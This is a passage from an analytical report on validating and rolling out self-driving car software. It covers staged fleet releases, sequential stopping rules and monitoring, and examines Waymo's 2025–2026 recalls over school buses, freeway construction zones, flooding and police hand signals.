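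Crash records are another source of evidence, and outsiders can study them. IIHS independently found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, so Waymo's reviewers can't have been approving terrible software for years. But crash records only become available after the release decision, and they combine many software versions. As a simple remedy, a company could give its targets to an outside auditor before each evaluation, and the auditor could publish whether the release met them. The targets could stay secret, but the auditor would notice if the company changed them.

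### Overruling a failed test

No single criterion is decisive at Waymo, so the Board could in principle approve a candidate that had missed a target. It would have a reason to do so if the release were late and expensive. Critics can fairly question the purpose of a target that the Board can weigh against eleven others.

Some discretion is statistically justified because false alarms add up across criteria, just as they do across groups of scenes. With twelve independent criteria and a 5% false alarm rate in each, 46% of good candidates would miss at least one target. Some of those releases would contain safety fixes, and delaying them would hurt people too. Rigid rules would also tempt staff to set targets low enough for every release to meet.

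Companies can keep some discretion and still set firm limits. They could let a few failures block a release, such as a confirmed regression in how the car behaves around children, and treat the rest as warnings that call for more testing. They could also require the Board to explain in writing why it accepted each missed target, and later compare how those releases and the others performed on the road. If the releases with exceptions did worse, the Board would know it had been too lenient.

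### Good averages and unacceptable behaviour

Koopman mainly objects to judging safety by an average. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen imagine that self-driving cars halve the number of road deaths, but that everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also imagine that the cars cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but that all the remaining victims die because a car rolled through a stop sign. Few people would accept either outcome, although both would look excellent in a comparison with human drivers.

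Koopman and Widen give several reasons why a predicted drop in total deaths isn't enough to justify release. They argue that a new technology shouldn't shift danger onto people who are already vulnerable, and quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who wrote that saving 1,000 car occupants might not justify killing 100 more pedestrians. They also point out that the law judges individual acts. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone can't use 40 years of careful driving as a defence, and Koopman and Widen want to hold companies to the same standard. Finally, they warn that a faulty update can cause a cluster of crashes across the fleet before anyone withdraws it. A prediction that assumes failures are independent wouldn't account for such a cluster.

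This argument came up after the school bus incidents, when the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were operating. Waymo declined, and told a local television station that its cars injured pedestrians in 12 times fewer crashes than human drivers did. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman replied that a good overall record doesn't entitle a driver to break the law around children. He wants a robotaxi to drive only in situations where it is at least as safe as a careful and competent human would be "in that same situation".

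Koopman also estimated that Waymo did worse than people at this task. Its roughly 200 cars in Austin had 24 recorded violations, or 12 per 100 cars, compared with about one per 100 human drivers. A robotaxi covers about four times as many miles in a week as a private car, so the gap per mile would be about threefold. That is still hard to reconcile with Waymo's statement that it was working towards "exceptional driving performance" around school buses.

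He called the incidents "a collapse of Waymo's safety argument", which goes too far if it means the whole argument, because Waymo's low crash rate is real and the recall report lists no collisions. But the incidents undermine Waymo's claim that its review keeps serious regressions off the road, especially since, according to The Machine Record, most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. They also support Koopman's point that millions of safe miles on older software couldn't show how the new version would behave.

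A reader of Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* objected that nearly all human drivers commit several violations a day, and that a car that is worse in a few rare situations may still prevent many deaths and injuries. Koopman answered that the overall effect will take years to establish, and that society will meanwhile compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time.

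In Austin, the public probably didn't have to accept the fault to get the benefit, though the reader would be right if it had. Koopman noted that the school district had used a bus-tracking app since 2016 and that school bus stops and times are generally public, so Waymo could have avoided many of the encounters and kept most of its service running. An average safety record is useful for deciding whether a city should have robotaxis at all, but it is a poor reason to release or keep a version with a known dangerous fault that the company could fix or avoid.

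Koopman's standard is hard to apply in practice because engineers can divide driving into thousands of situations, and even a car that exactly matched a careful driver in all of them would test slightly worse in about half by chance. Koopman limits the standard to clear-cut cases, and suggests federal tests for behaviour at stopped school buses, stop signs, red lights, crosswalks and railway crossings. Under such a rule, the crowd update could be released only if the car waited for a slow walker to clear the crosswalk, however much time the new version saved.

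## Releasing in stages and watching the fleet

Suppose engineers have retrained the crowd update with more slow walkers, and the Safety Board has approved it. The company installs it in a small share of its cars, watches them, and adds more cars and cities as long as nothing goes wrong. This staged rollout limits the harm from any fault the tests missed.

Waymo writes a plan for each rollout. Favarò and colleagues describe releasing software in phases across the fleet and within each city, with extra monitoring at the start to check whether the cars drive as the reviewers predicted. The company also sets how many miles to allow in each city, because some approved conditions are more common in some cities than in others. Reviewers might approve the software for moderate rain everywhere, for example, but one city gets far more of it than another. Favarò and colleagues give no stage sizes, durations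 or stopping thresholds, so the plan below is invented, for a fleet the size of Waymo's, which Rivers puts at 4,488 cars.

| Stage | Cars | Where and when | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 (5%) | Two cities, with staff at the stadium on match days | One car touches a pedestrian or sets off before a slow walker is clear |
| 2 | 1,122 (25%) | Five cities | Close encounters are clearly more common than in cars with the old version |
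| 3 | 4,488 (100%) | Everywhere | Three cars in a week fail to stay stopped for a school bus |

The company should agree on the last column before the first car gets the update, because during a rollout somebody can nearly always find a reason not to count one bad turn.

### Which cars go first

It makes more sense to start with a few cars in a busy city than in a quiet suburb. The suburb seems more cautious, but the cars would learn little there about crowds. Dense groups of pedestrians are 50 times as common in San Francisco as in suburban Chandler. Sending the cars out empty would protect passengers, but not pedestrians.

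Waymo introduces other changes city by city. It first opened its new Ojai van to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). It allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas before pausing it in November (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

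Companies should end a stage after a certain number of relevant encounters rather than a certain number of days. A two-week stage in July would include hardly any school buses, and one between sports seasons would include no matches.

### Running both versions side by side

If some cars keep the old version, analysts can compare both versions in the same conditions. If they instead compared the new version's first month with the old version's last month, the weather, the school calendar and the number of sports matches would differ. The company should choose which cars get the update at random within each depot. If it updated its newest cars, an apparent improvement might come from their cleaner sensors.

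The size of each group determines how soon analysts can detect a difference. On the invented scorecard, turns with a post-encroachment time (PET) under one second rose from 12 to 18 per 1,000. If the fleet makes 5,000 such turns a week and half the cars have the new version, analysts need about 2.6 weeks for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. They need 3.8 weeks with a quarter of the cars and 16 weeks with 5%. A 25% stage is therefore nearly as informative as an even split and exposes half as many people to the new version, while a 5% stage is useful only for catching glaring faults.

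The two groups also affect each other. If a car with the new version clears the junction quickly, the car with the old version behind it gets through sooner too, so the comparison understates the benefit. Pedestrians can't tell the versions apart, so if some cars become pushier, people may grow warier of all of them. The company could avoid this by using the new version in every car near the stadium after one match and the old version after the next, but collecting enough matches would take a whole season.

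### A regression at school buses

The network that predicts how crowds move also helps the car deal with school buses. Suppose the fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week, about one per car. Suppose also that the old version wrongly passes one in 10,000, and a regression in the new version raises that to one in 1,000. The table shows how soon the company could see the new version fail.

| Share of fleet with the new version | Buses met per week | Average failures per week | Chance of any failure in a week | Time for a 95% chance of one |
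|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 0.25 | 22% | 12 weeks |
| 25% | 1,250 | 1.25 | 71% | 17 days |
| 100% | 5,000 | 5 | 99% | 4 days |

A clean first week at the 5% stage is very weak evidence against such a regression. If analysts had put its probability at 5% beforehand, a clean week would lower that only to 4%. A single failure would raise it to 30%, because the old version would have had only a 2.5% chance of failing in that many encounters. One failure in the first stage is therefore enough reason to pause and investigate.

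Once the whole fleet has the update, one failure is much weaker evidence of a regression, since even the old version fails about once every two weeks. An alarm that goes off at three or more failures in a week would detect the regression in its first week 87.5% of the time. At the old failure rate, it would give a false alarm in 1.4% of weeks, which gives a 53% chance of at least one in a year. If the company monitored 50 independent behaviours this way, it would have a false alarm in about half of all weeks.

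Two weeks at 5% of the fleet followed by two weeks at 25% would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure before the full release. But a company that updates every four weeks would spend the whole time between releases on these two stages. One week at each stage would reduce the chance to 78%.

Releasing to fewer cars at a time reduces the harm between the first failure and the fix. Waymo's school bus hotfix reached its last car 18 days after the decision to send it. Over 18 days, the hypothetical regression would cause about 13 more failures if every car had it, but fewer than one if only 5% did. Smaller stages don't make the fault easier to find, because the new version still has to meet 1,000 buses on average before its first failure, however many cars share those encounters.

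Looking for the regression in simulation beforehand is much quicker. In 20,000 simulated encounters, which a company could run overnight, the old version would fail about twice and the new one about 20 times. An alarm that went off at eight failures would be wrong about once in 1,000 tests, whichever version was running. But the simulation has to include whatever triggers the fault. In Waymo's case, some cars stopped for the bus and then drove on, so a test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have recorded a pass.

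### Stopping rules for people who check every day

Analysts watching a rollout will look at the numbers every day, but ordinary significance tests assume they look once, at a time fixed in advance. If they test on each of 20 days and stop the first time the result is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 25%. This is informally called "peeking" (*Design-Based Confidence Sequences*, 2022). The opposite mistake is to extend a failed test until the software passes by luck (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, 2025).

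A sequential test allows for repeated looks. The classic version, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, compares how well two failure rates explain the results so far. For the school buses, the rates are one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. After *n* buses and *k* failures, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is approximately

*L* = *k* ln 10 − 0.0009*n*.

Each failure raises *L* by 2.3, and each bus lowers it by 0.0009. If the company accepts a 1% chance of rejecting a good version and a 5% chance of passing a bad one, it stops the rollout when *L* rises above ln(0.95/0.01), or 4.55, and passes the version when *L* falls below ln(0.05/0.99), or −2.99. Between those limits, it keeps watching. The version therefore passes after about 3,300 buses without a failure, and the rollout stops if there are three failures within the first 2,600 buses.

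The guarantee depends on the rates the company chooses. A version that failed at one bus in 2,500 would be four times as bad as the old one, yet more likely than not to pass this test. Betschinske and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal for driving systems on similar grounds, because it didn't ensure that the test would reliably reject every system worse than the acceptable limit. If one in 2,500 is unacceptable, the company has to use that as its bad rate, and passing without a failure then takes about 10,000 buses. Betschinske and colleagues see the main benefit of sequential testing as the freedom to stop or continue at any time, rather than a shorter minimum test.

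Technology companies already use such methods. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at Uber that monitors new app features with a sequential test and decides automatically when to move to a larger stage. A newer approach, the confidence sequence, gives a range for the difference between two versions at every moment, with, say, a 95% probability that all the ranges contain the true difference. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) extends this to counts of events whose rate varies over time, as a taxi fleet's would between rush hour and 3 a.m. A large streaming company uses the method to monitor all its comparisons of old and new versions, and once detected a rise in calls to customer service this way.

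A robotaxi company could sensibly automate the decision to stop a rollout, but people should decide whether to expand it, because a lack of alarms may only mean that the cars haven't yet encountered a situation that the new behaviour handles badly.

Monitoring has to continue after the full release, because the surroundings change even if the software doesn't. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that the mix of hazards may shift over time, possibly because of the automated cars themselves. For instance, pedestrians might learn to step out in front of them. If analysts kept Wald's test running, 10,000 buses without a failure would lower *L* to −9, and it would take about four failures to bring it back to zero. A standard remedy, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, keeps the score from falling below zero, so a long good record can't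 delay the alarm.

### Where warnings come from

These calculations hold only if the company notices every failure. If it notices only half, the chance that the three-failure alarm detects the regression in a given week drops from 87.5% to 46%.

Companies can't watch every mile, so they use software to pick out events worth reviewing. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a "Critic" that looks for undesirable driving, both on the road and in simulation, and identifies where the driving software should improve. The same foundation model powers both the Critic and the driving software, which probably saves a lot of work. But it may also lead them to make the same mistakes, so a company needs some warnings that don't depend on its own models. For example, if the driving software misreads the flashing lights on an unusual bus, the Critic might record an ordinary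 overtaking manoeuvre.

Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework* (2020) describes a field safety programme that also collects concerns from employees, riders and others. Riders can report a frightening turn, but they may not notice a woman behind the car who had to jump back. School districts can have evidence that the company lacks, such as Austin's record of violations. Police officers see how cars respond to their instructions. In November 2026, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. A clip of the encounter spread widely, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

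Such reports are a poor measure of how often something happens, because people film strange events and complain where they know whom to call. They are useful mainly because engineers can search the fleet's recordings for similar events. One clip from a teacher might lead them to 30 more cases that the automatic detector had not flagged.

When several cars ask remote staff for help at the same junction, something there has usually changed, so these requests are often an early warning. But the requests can also cause problems. On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The company told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected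 area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests created a backlog, according to a statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, which also observed that some robotaxis were blocking others.

A small first stage wouldn't have revealed this weakness. Suppose ten requests arrive each minute and staff can answer only eight. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. If only 5% of the cars had the feature, there would be one request every two minutes and no queue. The crowd update could have the same problem if 20 cars needed help at once when a match ended. The company can test for this by sending its staff a realistic burst of simulated requests.

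### Early signs, and deciding what is new

Because failures are rare, analysts also watch leading indicators, more common events that tend to precede failures. Suppose the cars brake late for a stopped school bus 20 times as often as they pass one, and the regression makes both ten times as frequent. With 5% of the fleet on the new version, late braking in those cars would rise from an average of 0.5 cases a week to 5. These rates match those for failures across the whole fleet, so the three-event alarm would work as well with 224 cars as with 4,488.

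This only works if the fault affects the indicator. Waymo's cars that stopped for a bus and then drove on might never have braked late. A better indicator for that fault would be how often the planner nearly set off while the bus's lights were still flashing. Analysts can check an indicator against past releases by seeing whether versions with more warning events also had more failures.

Companies learn some true outcomes late, for instance when a school sends in its footage a month afterwards. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) discusses this problem for automated risk decisions in general, where companies have to monitor proxies until they know the outcomes.

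When an event comes in, the company has to decide whether it is new. At Waymo, field safety staff look for risks that are new or that nobody has accepted. Engineers can run the old version on the recording up to the moment of the car's mistake. If the old version makes the same choice, the release didn't cause the fault, although the fault may still be new to the company. They can then compare the event with the scene bank and the list of open bugs.

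A familiar type of event can still require a new decision. Suppose the Board accepted a bug because it delayed one car a month, and the bug now delays one car a day. Someone who checks only whether the bug is on the list will close the report. A repeated failure may also have a new cause, or an earlier fix may not have worked. Waymo's cars, for example, kept passing stopped school buses after the company's fix.

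### Rolling back, repairing or restricting

After confirming a fault, the company can return to the old version, send out a hotfix or restrict where the cars drive. Rolling back suits the crowd update, because the old version's main fault is that it blocks traffic. But rolling back also undoes the release's other fixes, and it doesn't help if both versions have the same fault. Cars have to finish their trips before they can change software, and the old version has to work with the current maps. Engineers should therefore test the rollback before they start releasing the new version.

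A hotfix keeps the release's improvements, but it is new software that engineers have tested in a hurry. Restrictions are usually fastest, since the company can stop sending cars to a place without changing how they drive. Werling and colleagues describe an example from BMW's system for motorway traffic jams, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road at up to 60 kilometres an hour. A team works around the clock to review every emergency stop in the fleet. If unexpected incidents cluster on one stretch of road, criteria set in advance require an immediate shutdown there. Werling and colleagues report that BMW's monitoring has found everything within expected norms, but give no figures.

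Companies can combine these options, as Waymo did on freeways in 2026. After its cars entered construction zones, it paused freeway rides and developed a software update, as Miller (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. It resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and on 11 November California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the state's motor vehicle department as saying the incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities too, which was sensible because the cars there share the same software and would share its faults.

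It takes more evidence to lift a restriction than to impose one. California acted less than a week after the incidents on Route 101 and Interstate 280, though Waymo's cars had also entered construction zones in May. By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 closed lanes without entering any for the company to be 95% confident that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. Some of these encounters could come from supervised drives, and many more from simulation. Potter reports that Waymo is continuing supervised drives on freeways.

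The three cars on Route 101 also show a weakness in the school bus calculation, which treats failures as independent. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so analysts should count the closures that the software misjudged as well as the cars that drove in. For the same reason, the company should close that road to the rest of its fleet as soon as the first car drives into the closure.

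## Behaviours that passed the tests and failed on the road

Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 include several faults that its pre-release tests had missed. The company gave NHTSA a dated account of each, so outsiders can follow two of the faults almost day by day: cars driving past stopped school buses, and cars entering closed freeway lanes. The accounts describe the fault, the decisions and the repair, but not the tests that the faulty software had passed, so outsiders can only infer why those tests missed the problem.

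### How a prediction update affected school buses

After Waymo changed its prediction method in the release of 20 August 2025, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA.

The software's priorities were probably wrong before August. Waymo's repair stopped the software from putting "get out of the way" above "stay stopped for a school bus". If earlier versions already had that order, it did no harm as long as they hardly ever predicted that the car would be in the bus's way. Engineers could have found the mistake without the new predictions by simulating a car waiting at a school bus, falsely telling the planner that the car was blocking the bus, and checking whether it stayed put. This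 kind of test, called fault injection, shows whether a planner behaves safely when the predictions are wrong, as they sometimes will be after any retraining.

Log replay would also have worked better here than in a stadium crowd. The bus and the car both stand still, so the recording stays valid until the new version tries to move, and that movement is the fault engineers are looking for. If the new version wrongly set off at one bus in 1,000, replaying 3,000 recorded stops for buses from the previous school year would have had a 95% chance of revealing the fault. Shadow mode would have worked for the same reason. Either test could still have missed the fault if, for example, the new version tended to stop a metre further forward than the old one and was in the bus's way only because of that.

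A prediction method can forecast pedestrians, cyclists and cars better on average and still be worse at judging whether a stationary bus is about to pull out. Waymo's new method may well have passed the usual check that forecasts have become more accurate.

### Eight weeks from the first event to the fix

Waymo had installed the August release on most of its cars by mid-September. On 22 September, one of these cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then carried on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo detected the event through field monitoring about a week after the wide release. Engineers recognised the fault only in October, when they analysed why Waymo's cars were passing stopped buses more often. They later established that the 22 September event was the first known case.

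On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo on a side street stopped beside a school bus. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes this event, which led the agency to open an investigation on 17 October after a media report. It is unclear whether this is the event in Waymo's report, because the car in that report slowed and this one stopped. The Atlanta manoeuvre does fit Waymo's explanation, because a car at the front corner of a bus is in the bus's way.

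The rise in incidents was hard to interpret because American schools reopen in August and early September, so cars would have passed more stopped buses per mile that month even with unchanged software. Analysts need to know the number of buses passed as a share of all stopped buses encountered. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, a letter dated 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for every relevant test and simulation, with the metrics, criteria and findings. Full answers would show whether Waymo had ever tested the August release with a simulated bus that stayed stopped for as long as a real one does.

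Waymo's recall report doesn't include the number of encounters with buses, and mileage is a poor substitute. NHTSA put Waymo's driverless mileage at about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, the cars drove roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November, when the last car received the fix. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November, or about one per 1.5 million miles. The cars must have passed buses more often than that, because the first known event didn't lead to a citation.

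Waymo decided on the hotfix 38 days after that event. Engineers needed only six days to validate it and begin installation, so most of the delay came from recognising the problem and developing a change. Waymo could meanwhile have reduced the danger by returning to the software version it used before August, or by keeping its cars away from school bus routes at the start and end of the school day. The recall report mentions neither. The citations that began three days after the event might have justified such a step, though a single car slowing to 5 mph would hardly have done so.

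### Incidents after the fix

In a November 2025 letter, Austin's school district listed 19 times Waymos had illegally passed its buses, once only moments after a student had crossed, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The district also told NHTSA of five November incidents that occurred after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

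Those five incidents are weak evidence against the hotfix. Waymo installed it gradually between 5 and 17 November, so a car that passed a bus on 10 November may still have had the old software. Investigators need to know exactly which version each car had, and NHTSA asked for that information.

Waymo's cars probably also passed buses for reasons unrelated to the August release. Waymo linked 12 citations nationwide to the fault. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven of the district's 19 cases either had another cause or didn't lead to a citation that Waymo knew of. Waymo's engineers were also analysing "increased rates" of such events, which suggests that some had happened earlier. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). The new prediction method can't have caused any that happened before 20 August.

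An incident on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the last car received the fix, involved another cause. An empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus facing the other way and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators. Five other vehicles passed the bus, one of them behind the Waymo. Two days later, Austin's schools reported another incident, with a bus on a special-needs route.

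The hotfix corrected the software's priorities, but even if it worked perfectly it would not have prevented the incident on 12 January, because a member of the remote staff gave the car wrong information. Tests of the driving software can easily miss such errors if engineers assume that remote staff answer correctly. To test the staff as well, a company can show them recorded bus scenes during normal shifts and count the wrong answers. If staff are wrong about one bus in 200 and the cars ask about 400 buses a week, the cars will receive two wrong answers a week on average.

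A company could require a second person to agree before a car moves off. If each person were wrong once in 200 times and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in 40,000 times. But two people looking at the same blurred video are likely to make the same mistake. NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote assistants at school buses almost six weeks before the January incident.

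### The federal recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 cars, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, as St-Pierre (2026) notes in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential, and opening a query doesn't mean it has found the fix inadequate, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

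The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it, because the cars also drove much further in that period than during the weeks of the fault. Waymo's mileage totals imply roughly 80 million driverless miles between 17 November 2025 and the end of March 2026, compared with 18 million while the faulty release was in wide use. If the fix had cut the rate of incidents per mile by three-quarters, slightly more than half of all the incidents would have happened after it. This rough calculation ignores school holidays and any incidents before September. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how many buses the cars encountered.

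Austin's public figures don't account for the majority. The district had already listed 19 cases in November 2025, and Koopman later counted 24, so most of the known Austin cases happened before the fix was complete or within days of it. NHTSA must have counted others, perhaps from other cities, later months or Waymo's own records.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. During the weeks of the fault, it had received about 1.7 citations a week. Receiving none in the roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and the opening of the query suggests, by the rule of three, that the weekly rate had fallen by at least 90%. That holds only if police and schools were still issuing citations as readily as before, and some incidents may not have led to citations.

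If Waymo's statement is correct, the cars may well behave properly now. But the statement also implies that citations continued until about March, four months after Waymo finished installing the fix.

### Closed freeway lanes in spring 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the next day. It restricted freeway driving until the company had better information about closures and a better way of responding to them, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA.

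This response suited the Phoenix cases, where the authorities had planned the closures. It didn't stop seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area from driving between cones into lanes with active construction on 18 May. Waymo found that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the causes.

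The construction-zone recall covers driving systems dating back to March 2022, whereas the school bus recall covers only eleven weeks of releases. The construction-zone fault was therefore probably an old weakness that became visible once the cars carried passengers on freeways. Engineers would not have found such a fault by comparing a new version with its predecessor, because both would have failed the same scenes. They needed an absolute standard, such as never entering a lane that cones have closed.

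They also needed scenes with two hazards at once. A car that correctly handles a row of cones or a swerving lorry on its own may steer between the cones when a lorry beside them swerves towards it. Fifty kinds of hazard make 1,225 pairs, which is a lot to test, so engineers can start with the pairs in which avoiding one hazard leads the car into the other. The school bus fault was a similar conflict, between waiting for a bus and getting out of its way.

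Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. Waymo reported the recall to NHTSA on 12 June, according to the agency's acknowledgement letter. It began installing new software on 16 June, but a version of its report dated 17 June still describes the remedy only in general terms. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June.

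The new software recognised construction zones better and gave them more priority over other freeway hazards. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in one. Slowing down helps even if recognition remains imperfect, because a car's braking distance at 25 mph is about a seventh of what it is at 65 mph.

The weak point was that engineers had few failures to learn from. Waymo's report lists 13 cars, but on only three dates. If each date involved a single closure, the engineers had only three examples of closures the software mishandled. Two involved missed ramp signs, and one involved driving between cones. Because one type of failure appeared only once in three examples, the formula for new types of incident gives a one in three chance that the next failure will be of an unseen type. An estimate from three examples is barely more than a guess, but it should have made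 Waymo cautious about declaring the problem solved.

### Eleven more entries in the autumn

Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026, according to Rivers's account of recall report 26E086. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the recall report's words as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. The phrase suggests that the update worked more by keeping cars away from closures than by helping them recognise cones. On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

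Waymo reported three entries into closures after its 6 November update. Press accounts date three entries near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, to 5 November, and entries before the update can't show whether it worked. The recall report is the better source, since Waymo has the records of each car. If the press date is also right, the Burlingame cars were among the first eight.

Those three entries show that the update hadn't solved the problem, but they don't show that it had made the driving worse. At the earlier rate of eight entries in 37 days, three days would bring 0.65 entries on average, and three or more would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the cars failed independently. But if the same closure caused all three entries, they count as one failure, and the chance of at least one failure in three days is up to 48%.

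The accounts of the recall mention no entries between the return to freeways on 25 June and 1 October. At the autumn rate, there would have been about 21 in those 14 weeks. Waymo may not have started counting until October. If there really were no entries that summer, a company that looked only at the summer's results would have concluded that its June fix worked. In that case, something changed in the autumn, such as the amount of freeway driving, the types of roadworks or the software. The November recall also includes Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not. Waymo's reports don't include the number of miles its cars drove on freeways or the number of closures they passed correctly, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate for either season.

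California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, citing the construction-zone entries and the car that had tried to pass the highway patrol, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo paused freeway driving nationally on 18 November, as Hogan reports, and filed the recall the next day. It had no final fix, so its interim remedy was to keep all 4,488 cars off freeways. One press report gives 3,871 cars, the number in the June recall.

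In April and May, Waymo's committee responded to groups of entries within a day. In the autumn, the company kept its cars on at least some freeways for more than five weeks after the entries resumed, and a state regulator imposed the first broad restriction. The second or third entry should have been enough to stop freeway rides, because the company had already found the same weakness twice that year. In Waymo's defence, nobody had been hurt, and eight incidents spread over five weeks are easier to mistake for isolated errors than seven on one day.

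### Flooded roads and police hand signals

An event on 20 April 2026 led to the recall over flooded roads. An empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit and detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo began using weather rules and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May, and NHTSA asked for an amended report describing that remedy.

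A restriction like this works only if the company can predict where floods will occur. A burst pipe can flood a road on a dry day, and a car that meets the water will behave as the car did on 20 April. Better testing might well have caught this fault. The car had detected the water, so engineers could have given the planner a simulated detection of deep water at different speeds.

Waymo's second recall of 19 November concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes one case in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. The software apparently treated an instruction as over once it could no longer detect the officer. Engineers can test for this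 by hiding a simulated officer behind a passing lorry for two, five or ten seconds. The fault would matter on every match day at the stadium, where people constantly walk between the car and the officer. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November, two weeks before it filed the recall.

The table shows how quickly Waymo responded to each fault that it had to find on the road.

| Fault | First known event | First fix or restriction | Days between them |
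|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | First cars receive the hotfix, 5 November | 44 |
| Construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Freeway restrictions, 20 April or soon after | 9 or slightly more |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Restrictions on faster roads, 20 April | 0 |
| Closed lanes in autumn | 1 October 2026 or soon after | Software update, 6 November | Up to 36 |

Waymo acted within days when it restricted where the cars drove, and took five or six weeks when it relied on new software. Floods and freeways are easy to avoid, but school buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city. To avoid the buses, Waymo would have had to suspend much of its service twice a day, as Austin's schools wanted.

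### Similar faults at other companies

Cruise's collision with a San Francisco bus in 2023 closely resembles the school bus fault, because it also followed a release that had made one kind of prediction worse. Cruise updated its 300 cars within two days of the crash. Waymo had ten times as many cars to update and took 18 days after deciding to do so, probably in part because it had to validate the hotfix and install it in stages.

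In Zoox's recall over unnecessary lane crossings, as in the closed-lane case, one update didn't fix everything. But Zoox knew its first fix was partial, so it had reason to keep looking for the remaining failures. Tesla estimated how many of its poor-visibility crashes an update might have affected. Waymo could publish a similar analysis for school buses by running the hotfix on each recorded incident and reporting how many it would have prevented.

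### Testing a fix on failures it wasn't built for

Catching Waymo's school bus and flood faults would take different tests. The school bus fault was a side effect of a general change, and engineers can look for such side effects with a fixed set of scenes. Even millions of miles of driving might include only a few flooded roads, so engineers have to simulate the danger or keep the cars away from it until they have done so.

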